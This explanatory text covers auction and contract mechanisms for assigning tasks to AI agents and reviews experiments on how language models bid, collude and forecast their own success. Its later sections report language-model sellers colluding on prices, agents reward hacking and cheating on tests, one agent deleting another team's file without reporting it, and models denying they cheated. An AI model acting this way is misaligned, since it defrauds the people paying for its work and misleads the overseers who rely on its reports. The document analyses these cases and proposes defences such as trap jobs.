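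VCG payments don't suit a manager who wants all the tasks finished as early as possible, because they rely on minimising total working time. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten agents, and agent A needs 59 minutes for each task while the others need 60. The assignment with the least total working time gives all ten tasks to A, which finishes after almost ten hours. Giving each agent one task would take one hour. Nisan and Ronen proved that with n agents the VCG rule never takes more than n times the shortest possible time, and that no truthful deterministic rule can guarantee less than twice the shortest time. They conjectured that no such rule can guarantee better than n times, which Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved in 2023. This is a worst-case result, and typical schedules may be much better, but a manager with a tight deadline may have to choose between honest bids and a fast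 schedule.

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* that Nisan and Ronen also found that the designer can do much more when it can check costs and actions after the work is finished. Such checks may be easier with software agents than with shipping companies, since a host can record how long a program ran.

### Paying for success

So far we have assumed that the contractor always delivers. In work from about 2002, Porter and colleagues modeled agents that each have a private chance of success as well as a private cost. They called this fault-tolerant mechanism design.

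Suppose a finished task is worth $10 to the manager, and an attempt costs the agent the same whether or not it succeeds:

| | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | $1 | 30% | 0.3 × $10 − $1 = $2 |
| Agent Y | $3 | 90% | 0.9 × $10 − $3 = $6 |

A second-price auction on cost alone picks X and pays it $3. The manager gets work worth $3 on average, so on average it gains nothing. The manager would do better to ask for the chances of success too, but then the agents may exaggerate them. If it picked the agent with the highest stated chance and paid a fixed bonus for success, every agent would claim 100%. The ordinary VCG payment also fails, because the winner's payment would rise with the chance it claims.

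The remedy is a success-contingent payment, which depends on whether the finished work passes a check. The manager still chooses the agent with the highest stated value after costs, but pays it

(value of the actual result) − (expected value of the best alternative).

If both agents are honest, Y wins and the best alternative is X's $2. Y receives $10 − $2 = $8 if it succeeds and pays $2 if it fails. Its expected profit is 0.9 × $8 − 0.1 × $2 − $3 = $4. The manager gains $2 whether Y succeeds or fails.

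Now suppose X falsely claims a 90% chance. Its stated value is $8, so it wins, and the best alternative is now Y's $6. X receives $4 if it succeeds and pays $6 if it fails. Its real chance is 30%, so its expected profit is 0.3 × $4 − 0.7 × $6 − $1 = −$4.

Without fines, the manager could only withhold payment after a failure, and X would profit from lying. It would collect $4 three times in ten, or $1.20 on average, for attempts that cost it $1 each. But the fines can be large. In an example from Porter and colleagues, the winner spends 60 on the attempt, receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so it risks losing 170 for an expected profit of 19. An agent can't credibly enter such an auction without a deposit or an owner who will cover its debts.

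The rule also does not correct honest mistakes. If X mistakenly believes that it succeeds 90% of the time, it makes the same bid as the liar, wins, and loses the same $4 on average. The manager still gets its $6 if X can pay the fines, but the work goes to an agent worth $2 when one worth $6 was available. If Y underestimates its chance of success at 20%, it expects an attempt to be worth less than it costs and does not bid, and no payment rule can correct that. Whether AI agents can forecast their own success is therefore a separate question from whether they have a reason to report their forecasts honestly.

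The manager can also be dishonest. Once it has Y's good work, it could call the result a failure and collect $2 instead of paying $8. To prevent this, someone else has to run the check, or both sides have to agree in advance on an automatic test.

The method extends to several tasks whose values are independent, but Porter and colleagues proved that the manager can lose money when tasks are valuable only in combination. Suppose only A can do the repair and only B can write the tests, each at a cost of $1, and the shop gains $10 only if it gets both. Since the gain depends on both agents, the rule credits each with the full $10, less the other's $1 cost, and pays each $9. The shop spends $18 to gain $10. No other rule can rule out such a loss to the manager while making honesty the best policy, choosing the best assignment and letting honest agents expect no loss. The same impossibility holds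 when one task can't start until another succeeds. For that case, Porter and colleagues offer a rule under which honesty is best only if everyone else is honest, and the manager may still lose money. Most software projects have tasks of this kind, so the result seriously limits the use of truthful auctions for them.

### Scoring price and quality together

Many results fall somewhere between success and failure, and bids may differ in speed or quality as well as price. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) analyses scoring auctions, in which the buyer announces a formula that combines price and quality into one number, and the bidder with the best score wins.

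In the earlier example, delay costs the shop $2 an hour, so the shop could score each offer as its price plus $2 per hour and choose the lowest score. If A's true cost is $6 for a one-hour repair and B's is $4 for a three-hour repair, truthful bids score 8 and 10, so A wins. If the winner is paid its own price, A will add a margin to its cost, as in an ordinary auction. In a second-score auction, A only has to match the best losing score of 10, which it can do by finishing in an hour for $8. Bidding truthfully is then the best strategy, for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

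Under either payment rule, bidders have a reason to choose a sensible speed. Suppose A could also do the job in three hours for $3. The slower repair would save A $3 in costs but add $4 to its score, so A should offer the one-hour repair whatever margin it plans to add.

Che found that the buyer can gain by giving quality less weight in the formula than it is worth to the buyer, because this cuts the profits of the most efficient suppliers. The buyer then has to stick to the formula even when it would prefer a different offer. A contract-net manager can't make this commitment because it can keep its ranking method private and change it after seeing the bids. The buyer also has to be able to verify the quality in the formula, which is much easier for completion time than for the readability of code.

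### How language models bid

A language model may not infer that honest bidding is in its interest. Most experiments so far use selling auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and an honest bid is what the item is worth to the bidder. Bidding below that value corresponds to a contractor asking for more than its cost.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, gave four older models values between $0 and $49 in second-price auctions with three bidders. They compared sealed bids with an ascending clock, in which the price rises step by step and each bidder only has to say whether it wants to stay in. The average gap between bid and value was:

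| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models' written plans suggest why the sealed bids were low. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. Briefly explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Prompting the models to think about the other bidders raised it from $3.16 to $3.93.

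Newer models mostly avoid this problem. Across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error was three cents. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. Many of its plans mistook the auction for one in which winners pay their own bids, and correctly derived the best bid for that kind of auction. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. This suggests that a manager using a second-price rule should describe it in the usual words.

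Auctions in which winners pay their own bids were harder for the older models. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o's bids missed the theoretical optimum by 28% in these auctions and by 9% in second-price auctions, while GPT-5-mini's missed by less than 1% in both. Strong models can evidently calculate a profitable margin when they are told how their rivals' values are distributed. In a real task market, they would have to estimate that distribution, and their estimates could differ.

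Albayaydh and Zhao ran a second-price auction 30 times with each of two Llama models. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 for this bidder in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 once and between 75 and 100 in the other trials. The inexact bids did not change the winner because the next-highest value was only 65. With closer competition, a bid of 75 could lose to a bidder with a lower value, and a bid of 100 could win at a loss.

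The same models were less impressive at bargaining. Two agents had to divide two goods, and each agent valued a different good twice as much as the other one. Splitting both goods evenly achieves 75% of the best possible joint value. When the agents reached a deal in free conversation, they averaged 75% with one model and 76% with the other, barely better than an even split. A fixed message format with automatic checks raised the averages to 78% and 83%. In a third test, three agents agreed on how to share five tasks in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect this was partly because the test required all three to accept exactly the same assignment within six rounds. Both models are small and well behind the leading ones, so these results are weak evidence about what current agents would do.

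### VCG payments in a market for model calls

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IEMAS*, apply VCG payments to routing requests among agents with different owners. They describe the system as a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both state prices. An intermediary gathers a small batch of requests and predicts each agent's cost, response time and answer quality for each request. It then looks for the assignment with the highest total value after costs. The predictions take into account which agent has already processed the earlier part of a conversation, because that agent can reuse stored results (its KV cache) instead of reading everything again.

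Each request goes to one agent, and each agent has a fixed number of free slots, so a standard network-flow method can find the exact optimum that VCG requires. To calculate the payments, the intermediary solves the problem again for each request with that request left out. Each client pays the cost of serving its request plus the value that other clients lose because the request is included. If one slot is left, serving a request costs $2, and two clients value an answer at $10 and $7, the client with the higher value gets the slot. It pays $7, which is $2 for the work plus the $5 the other client would have gained.

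Liu and colleagues prove truthfulness only for the clients, although their abstract claims truthful reporting of capabilities. They assume that agents report their costs honestly because the intermediary can count the tokens they use. But a token count doesn't show what each token costs the agent to produce, or whether the answer needed that many. This is a large gap because the private costs that matter most in task assignment are those of the agents doing the work. The paper tests truthfulness with four scripted bidders, one honest and the others bidding high, low or at random. The honest bidder earned the most over 100 rounds, as the theorem predicts, but a test with scripted bidders can't show how language models would bid.

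The efficiency results are good but less uniform than the headline saving of 35% suggests:

| Benchmark | Average cost with IEMAS | Cheapest of the other routers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 27% less |
| QuAC (long conversations) | 15.9 | 15.4 | 3% more |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 28.7 | 34.2 | 16% less |

The 35% saving is relative to a router that was not the cheapest alternative on CoQA. Much of the saving on CoQA probably comes from reusing stored results, which IEMAS did for 80% of the text, compared with 53% for the best alternative. A router could also try to reuse stored results without charging anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the payments contributed.

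### Collusion among language-model sellers

Truthful payment rules protect the manager from bidders who act alone. In Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, five language-model sellers faced five language-model buyers over 30 rounds. A unit was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer, which made $90 the competitive price. The main experiments used GPT-4.1:

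| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers could not message each other | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers could message each other | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a warning about monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from a "CEO" to raise profits | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could talk coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they earned less in total, apparently because their prices lost them trades. Profits vary so much between sessions that the difference in earnings may be due to chance. The effect of pressure on prices is much clearer. Monitoring lowered prices when it was the only addition, but made almost no difference once the sellers' instructions included a threat to decommission them for low margins. An owner who tells its agent to maximise profit could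 undo the manager's precautions.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents reached prices above the competitive level, even though they didn't communicate and their instructions didn't mention coordination. The result was sensitive to small changes in the prompt's wording. The paper also reports a study in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a ban written into the prompt did not.

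In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether such prices depend on a threat, as in a real cartel, where a member who undercuts the others expects them to retaliate. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's next moves with those in the original. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only one, based on GPT-5.2, punished the cut. Most of the others followed fixed habits that ignored the rival, such as sticking to familiar-looking numbers. After training against a rival that kept undercutting them, however, some small models learned to match its cuts, and in four of nine training runs they did so firmly enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable.

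These were pricing and trading games, and bidders for tasks may behave differently. Still, a manager's remedy for high bids depends on their cause. Blocking messages between bidders won't help if they are all overcharging out of habit. An outside bidder with lower prices would easily undercut such bidders, but bidders that had learned to punish price cuts might retaliate.

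## Commitment, withdrawal and failed work

An award settles who should do a task and at what price. The task can still fail if the winner has taken on too much, leaves for a better job, crashes, or delivers a result that doesn't work.

### What a bid commits an agent to

Bids bind the bidder in both Smith's protocol and FIPA's version. The manager commits to much less, since it can award the task to nobody or end a contract halfway. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) points out that this worked because Smith's nodes were not self-interested. Losing its effort without compensation would matter to a self-interested contractor.

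Binding bids cause trouble when a node has several outstanding. If a node has made five bids, each with an independent 20% chance of winning, it has a 33% chance of winning no tasks, a 41% chance of winning one, and a 26% chance of winning two or more. Since a node must take every task it wins, some nodes can end up with long queues while others are idle, and an urgent task can wait behind a trivial one. Smith was looking into letting urgent tasks interrupt others, but had not found a way to decide which tasks should be allowed to do so.

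Letting nodes refuse awards, as the Irvine system did, would prevent multiple awards but require extra messages. If a manager's first three choices refuse and the fourth accepts, the manager sends four awards and receives four replies instead of sending one message.

Allowing each node only one outstanding bid would also prevent them, but nodes would waste time waiting for deadlines. With ten-minute deadlines and a 20% chance of winning each time, a node would wait 50 minutes on average for a job. Telling losing bidders sooner would help only when managers made awards before the deadline. Smith called CNET's choices on these points "only tentative".

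### The eager bidder problem

*The eager bidder problem* (Schillo, Fischer and Kray, 2001) describes the same difficulty from the bidder's side. An agent in many negotiations at once has to decide when to set aside resources for a task. If it does so when it bids, it may turn down other work and then lose the bid, but if it waits until it wins, it may have promised more than it can do.

Suppose an agent has room for two jobs and wins 20% of its bids. If it reserves room for every bid, it can have only two bids open at a time and will win 0.4 jobs on average. If it reserves nothing and makes 20 bids, it will win four jobs on average and fail to deliver about half of them.

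Schillo and colleagues compared an ad hoc solution, two more complex strategies, and a new statistical method. They found that none was best for every problem, and gave criteria for choosing among them.

An agent can use statistics to overbook, as an airline does when it sells more tickets than it has seats. With five bids outstanding, the agent in the example has only a 6% chance of winning more than the two jobs it has room for. With ten, the chance is 32%. An agent that knows how much it would lose by breaking a commitment can work out how many bids to risk. These figures assume that each bid wins or loses independently, but if the agent's rivals are all busy at the same time, it may win all its bids.

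Agents can also commit in stages. A bidder first makes a provisional bid without reserving any capacity. The manager provisionally accepts the best bid. The bidder only then checks whether it still has capacity, and either confirms or withdraws. The manager's final acceptance binds both sides. The trucks in MARS similarly kept their old plans until the customer had agreed. Committing in stages adds at least two messages per task, and more if bidders withdraw and the manager has to turn to the next-best bids. It also works better among cooperative agents, because a self-interested agent loses nothing by making provisional bids on everything.

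### Leaving a contract for a price

Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed letting either side leave a contract by paying the other a decommitment penalty fixed in advance. The party that leaves needs no permission and gives no reason. If both penalties are zero, the contract binds neither side. If they are high enough, neither side will leave, so the contract is as binding as one of Smith's bids. Penalties between these extremes give levelled commitment.

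The traditional alternative is a contingency contract, which sets out what each side must do if certain things happen. Sandholm and Lesser saw three problems with using these for software agents. An agent's owner can't foresee every event that matters. Events can also matter in combination, so a contract covering ten possible events may need 1,024 clauses. And sometimes only one side can observe an event. If a contractor may leave when its server fails, and only the contractor can see the server, it can falsely claim a failure to get out of the contract. With a fixed penalty for leaving, neither side has to verify the other's reason.

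The dispatch centres in TRACONET would have benefited from being able to withdraw from a contract by paying a penalty. The centre that won delivery Y for $20 but failed to win delivery X lost $80. If it could have withdrawn for a $30 penalty, it would have lost only $30. An agent that can withdraw can also bid on a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins, and it can skip checking whether it could honour all its bids at once, a check that took up much of the centres' time.

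### A better offer after signing

Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which no binding contract is possible. (They call the manager the "contractor" and the contractor the "contractee".) A manager needs one task done, and a contractor has room for only one task. If the manager waits, it will find another contractor at a price equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, so it expects to pay $50. If the contractor waits, it will get another offer, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $110, so it expects to earn $55. The manager therefore won't sign a binding contract for more than $50, and the contractor won't sign one for less than $55.

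Suppose the manager and contractor agree on a price of $52.50. The manager can leave the contract by paying $30 and the contractor by paying $20. Later each side learns its own outside offer but not the other's, and the contractor has to decide first whether to leave.

The manager's choice is simple because the contractor has already decided. If the manager leaves, it pays its outside price plus $30. That total is less than $52.50 if the outside price is below $22.50, which has a 22.5% chance of happening.

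Suppose the contractor receives an offer of $80 for a job that takes the same amount of work. If it leaves, it has $60 after the penalty, which is more than the contract price. But if it stays, the manager might leave, and the contractor would then get the $80 job and the manager's $30 as well:

| | Manager's outside price is below $22.50 (22.5%) | Manager's outside price is above $22.50 (77.5%) | Average |
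|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor leaves | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Contractor stays | $110 | $52.50 | $65.44 |

The contractor may therefore stay in the hope that the manager will withdraw first. It leaves only for outside offers above about $87, whereas it would leave for any offer above $72.50 if it ignored the manager's option to withdraw. For an outside offer of x dollars, leaving pays x − 20 and staying pays an average of 0.225 × (x + 30) + 0.775 × 52.50. The two are equal when x is about 87.

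This waiting can hurt both sides. If the manager's outside price is $40, the manager stays too, since leaving would cost it $70. The contractor then earns $52.50, when it could have earned $60 by leaving. The manager pays $52.50, but would have paid $40 and received $20 if the contractor had left. If the two had to decide simultaneously, each would have a reason to wait for the other to leave.

Even so, both sides do better with this contract than without one:

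| | No contract | Contract with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's average cost | $50 | $45.80 |
| Contractor's average income | $55 | $61.70 |

The joint gain is about $10.90. It would be $12.80 if the contractor left for any offer above $72.50, so strategic waiting costs the two sides about $1.90. They keep the rest of the gain because each can still take a very good outside offer and otherwise fall back on the contract.

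The penalties in this example don't have to be exact. If the manager's penalty is so high that it never leaves, any contractor penalty between $2.50 and about $34 makes both sides better off. If the contractor's penalty is lower, what the manager collects when the contractor leaves doesn't make up for paying more than $50 when it stays. If the penalty is higher, the contractor usually has to accept a price below the $55 it could expect elsewhere.

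### When penalties help

Sandholm and Lesser also proved that penalties can improve contracts that both sides would have signed anyway. Say a manager and a contractor have a binding contract for $60, and the contractor could earn $40 on average elsewhere. There is a 10% chance that someone will later offer to do the same work for $10, and otherwise the manager will get no cheaper offer.

They could raise the price to $61 and let the manager withdraw by paying $21. The contractor then receives $61 on average even if the manager withdraws, because it keeps the $21 and can expect to earn $40 elsewhere. The manager pays $61 nine times out of ten and $31 the rest of the time, or $58 on average. Both are better off. This works whenever there is some chance that the manager's outside price will fall below what the contractor can expect to earn elsewhere, provided the contractor's possible outside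 offers have an upper limit. A mirror-image version gives the contractor the right to withdraw.

The freedom to leave sometimes does harm. In the first example, a contractor with an offer of $90 leaves and gains $17.50 compared with staying. If the manager's outside price is $95, the manager ends up paying $75 after receiving the penalty, which is $22.50 more than the contract price. Together they are $5 worse off than if the contractor had stayed. The theorem is about average results, and it assumes that both sides care only about those averages and know how likely the different outside offers are.

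The model also does not account for time. A contractor that quits a software repair after three hours may leave half-edited code, and the manager has less time to find a replacement. Sandholm and Lesser note that a penalty can rise over time, which would fit such cases better. As with fines for failure, the agent needs a deposit or an owner who will pay the penalty.

### Detecting failure and announcing the task again

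A contractor can also fail unintentionally. The manager can then announce the task again, but a crashed contractor sends no report, so the manager has to infer the crash from the lack of messages.

Suppose one contractor in ten crashes silently, and 95% of the others finish a repair within 30 minutes. If 30 minutes pass without a report, there is a 69% chance that the contractor has crashed and a 31% chance that it is slow. If the manager then announces the repair again, two agents may end up doing the same job. Duplicating a calculation wastes little, but two agents editing the same payment page could break it. The manager should therefore send a termination message first, in case the old contractor is still running. Regular progress reports would help the manager notice a crash sooner.

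The second-best bidder from the first round is an obvious replacement, but it may have since taken other work. A new announcement gets up-to-date bids but requires another round of messages.

New bidders should also know about the failure, because it is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Nobody can tell them apart in advance, so the first contractor has a 60% chance of success. After it fails, the task has an 87.5% chance of being hard, and the next contractor's chance of success is 37.5%. If an attempt costs $3 and the manager pays only for success, the first contractor needs at least $5 to break even and the second needs $8. A manager that hides the first failure may get a lower price, but only because the bidder overestimates its chance of success.

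### Reputation

A manager can stop hiring an agent that has let it down, and if managers share their records, others can avoid that agent too. This gives the agent a reason to do good work, as long as it expects enough future jobs. Suppose proper tests cost B $3 to write and careless ones cost $1, and nobody will notice careless work until after B has been paid. Careless work then saves B $2. If a good record is worth an extra 50 cents per job, B needs to expect more than four further jobs to be better off writing proper tests. B could also do careless work and return under a new name, unless newcomers have to accept worse terms or prove who they are.

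A short record is weak evidence of an agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has an 8% chance of succeeding at its first five jobs, so in a market with a hundred such agents, about eight will have perfect records after five jobs. Even a long record may not apply to a software agent's current version, because its owner can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name.

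### A market where the buyer judges the work

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, tested reputation in *Diagon*, the experimental market of 25 agents. In each round, every agent receives two tasks, which it can't keep or decline and must put up for auction. Bidders see the task, the reward, and the average share of the agreed price that the poster (here the manager) has paid in the past. They submit sealed bids, and the poster chooses a winner based on price, reputation and proposed approach, or rejects everyone. Each time a task goes unassigned, its reward rises by 15%, so it doubles after five failed attempts.

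A separate worker program does the task for the winning contractor. The poster then inspects the result and pays between 50% and 100% of the winning bid. The market records this percentage for both parties, so a poster that underpays and a contractor that delivers poor work both damage their reputations. Every six rounds, the poorest agent leaves the market and the richest one is copied. The copy has the same model and skills but no reputation.

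A poster keeps whatever it doesn't pay, so it can save up to $5 on a $10 contract by complaining about good work. Its record should eventually lead agents to raise their bids. If a poster pays 75% on average, an agent that wants to receive $10 has to bid $13.33.

Over three runs of 24 rounds, the agents ended up with 3.2 times as much wealth as agents that had to do all their own tasks, and the average quality score was 0.55 compared with 0.46. But about 42% of transactions ended in a dispute (between 40% and 44% in each run), and this rate showed no sign of falling.

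Much of the problem was that posters could not judge mediocre work. They could tell excellent results from obvious failures, but for work that scored below 0.5, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. A contractor that slightly improved a poor result could not count on being paid more. Unjustified disputes also did not become rarer over time.

Agents with better reputations tended to end up wealthier, but the correlation was 0.44, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation in wealth unexplained. The correlation also doesn't show that reputation caused the wealth, since an agent that is good at the work would tend to have both. Liu and colleagues also used seven facts available before payment to predict disputes. Given one disputed and one undisputed transaction, their model would pick out the disputed one 90% of the time. A market could use such predictions to send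 risky transactions to an independent reviewer before payment.

Several attempts to improve the market made it worse, although Liu and colleagues ran each variation only once, so small differences may be due to chance:

- Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes and lower payments to contractors. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that honest reviews of poor work cause conflict. If so, some of the extra disputes may have been justified.
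- Showing agents which model family they were dealing with reduced trade between families from 86% to 67% of the total, so fewer tasks went to specialists from other families.
- Removing poor agents more often worsened every measure that Liu and colleagues tested. In a longer run of 48 rounds, disputes increased after round 24.

Putting the money a poster withholds into a common fund seems worth trying, though the experiment did not include this change. The poster would then gain nothing by calling good work bad, but it would still need to be able to recognise good work.

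### Paying for results that an agent can fake

An automatic test avoids the poster's bias and doesn't get tired, but a contractor may find a way to pass it without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company had tested 20 models, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports some of the results that the tracker's front page leaves out:

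| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A test that measured only free space would have passed this work, and the manager would have paid in full.

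These scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat, so the rates don't carry over directly to ordinary contracts. In an auction, cheating could be more common than the average model's rate suggests, because agents that cheat have lower costs and can bid less. Suppose B spends $3 on proper tests for the checkout code, while another agent spends 50 cents on something that passes the shop's check. The other agent can bid $1 and win every time. Even if only one bidder in twenty works this way, that bidder will usually bid the lowest.

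The fines from the previous section don't solve this. They deterred agent X, which succeeds 30% of the time, from claiming a 90% chance of success because X had to pay when it failed. If X can make every failure look like a success, it collects $4 for every attempt, and each attempt costs it $1. The manager pays $4 for work worth $3 on average, so it loses $1, whereas honest bids would have earned it $2. Payments that depend on success can make agents honest about their abilities only if the agents can't fake the result.

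In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested something close to payment by results. In 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, Vaid told some agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see anyone else's submission, 33% of them cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

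A manager that announces a failed task again may want to attach the previous contractor's work so that the next contractor can build on it. If that work contains a cheat, attaching it may show the next contractor how to pass the test without doing the task. It would be safer to describe what is still missing and leave out the rejected work.

Asking the contractor doesn't help much either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

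A manager could instead keep some of its tests hidden or hire a separate agent to review the work, but reviewers also make mistakes. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni's benchmark avoids this problem by deliberately building shortcuts into its tasks in a way that lets software detect when an agent takes one.

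A manager could borrow this method by occasionally announcing a job that contains such a trap. Suppose cheating saves a contractor $2.50 per job, and one job in ten is a trap that always catches cheats. Cheating stops being profitable once getting caught costs the contractor more than $25. If the job pays $4, the contractor would have to risk more than $21 beyond that payment, either as a deposit or in future work.

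## Whether AI agents can predict their own success and cost

Fines, deposits and trap jobs can discourage an agent from lying or cheating, but they don't help an honest agent that misjudges what it can do.

### Ability, description and forecast

A language-model agent that receives an announcement for a payment-page repair can only predict whether it will succeed, whereas a node in Smith's sensing network could check whether it had the right sensor. The agent may be able to fix most faults of this kind, and its Agent Card may truthfully list the skill, but the manager's decision depends on whether it will fix this particular fault.

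Suppose B repairs 80% of the payment faults it attempts, and its card accurately lists payment page repair as a skill. If B states an 80% chance of success for every fault, including faults in old code that it usually fails to repair, the manager learns nothing from its bids that B's past record doesn't already show.

### What a forecast is worth

Fradkin and Krishnan's model of a cheap agent and a stronger, more expensive one shows how much depends on this. A finished task is again worth $10, and an attempt costs the cheap agent $1 and the strong agent $4. The cheap agent now succeeds on 50% of attempts and the strong agent on 80%, independently of each other.

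| Rule | Chance the task gets done | Average cost | Average value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the cheap agent | 50% | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Always use the strong agent | 80% | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Run both at once | 90% | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Bidding, if each agent knows whether it will succeed | 90% | $2.10 | $6.90 |

If the agents could predict their own success perfectly, the cheap agent would win in 50% of cases, for a gain of $9. Only the strong agent would bid in another 40%, for a gain of $6, and no agent would bid in the remaining 10%. The average gain would be 0.5 × $9 + 0.4 × $6 = $6.90.

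Now suppose that each agent knows only its average success rate. If the manager pays only for success, the cheap agent must charge $2 per success to break even, and the strong agent must charge $5. The manager gains an average of 0.5 × ($10 − $2) = $4 per task from the cheap agent and 0.8 × ($10 − $5) = $4 from the strong one, so bidding is worth no more than always using the same agent.

An imperfect forecast provides part of the benefit of a perfect one. Suppose the cheap agent's forecast is right four times in five, whether or not it can do the task, and the strong agent knows only its average success rate. When the forecast is favorable, the cheap agent succeeds 80% of the time and the manager gains an average of $7. Otherwise the manager uses the strong agent and gains an average of $4. The overall average is $5.50, about half of the possible improvement.

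### How to score a forecast

Calibration is the match between the probabilities an agent states and how often it succeeds. An agent that says 80% for each of ten tasks and completes eight is perfectly calibrated, but the manager can't tell from its forecasts which two it will fail. The agent also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the tasks it will complete than to those it won't. Bidding requires both, because the manager needs calibration to compare one agent's 80% with another's and discrimination to learn more from the forecasts than an average.

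The Brier score measures both at once. For each task, subtract the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the stated probability and square the difference, then take the average over all tasks. Lower scores are better. Brier skill compares the result with the score of a forecaster that always states the agent's true success rate:

skill = 1 − (agent's Brier score) / (Brier score of the constant forecast).

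Suppose an agent completes eight of ten tasks. If it predicts an 80% chance of success for every task, its Brier score is 0.16 and its skill is 0. If it predicts 60% for every task, its Brier score is 0.20 and its skill is −0.25. If it predicts 90% for the eight tasks it completes and 50% for the two it fails, its Brier score is 0.058 and its skill is 0.64.

### Six models on 93 repairs

Fradkin and Krishnan tested six models on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects, each with tests that check the repair. A model read the description of the fault and the commands for checking a solution. It then stated its probability of solving the task in one attempt and the number of tokens it would need. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these forecasts with actual attempts:

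| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Brier skill | Tokens used, as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | +0.060 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | +0.018 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | −0.111 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −0.111 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −0.195 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −0.305 | 10.9 |

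The models' success rates were within about five percentage points of each other, but their average forecasts differed by up to 31 points. A manager that trusted the forecasts would have wrongly concluded that some models were much more capable than others.

Only the two Claude models beat the constant forecast, and only slightly. GPT-5.2 would have had the same Brier skill if it had forecast 63.2% for every task. The differences between its forecasts therefore had no net effect on its score, though they may still have contained information that a statistical correction could extract.

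Part of the underconfidence may come from the setup. During the actual attempts, the models could run tests, see the results and revise their work. The forecasting prompt referred to "one attempt" and did not describe these tools, so the models may reasonably have made their forecasts for a harder task.

Every model underestimated its token use, and an underestimated cost leads directly to a bid that is too low.

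### From forecasts to bids

Fradkin and Krishnan did not let the models choose their own bids. They calculated each bid from the model's forecasts, so that bad bidding strategy could not affect the results. Suppose a contractor receives b if it succeeds, pays a penalty if it fails, and has the same costs either way. If p is its probability of success, its average profit is

p × b − (1 − p) × penalty − cost.

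Setting this to zero gives the break-even bid:

b = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

If a task costs $0.10 to attempt and the penalty for failure is $2, an agent that states a 90% chance of success bids ($0.10 + $0.20) / 0.9 = $0.33. An agent that states 60% bids ($0.10 + $0.80) / 0.6 = $1.50, more than four times as much, because it expects to pay the penalty more often. Errors in cost forecasts matter less here. If the first agent mistakenly expects to spend $0.01 instead of $0.10, its bid falls to $0.23.

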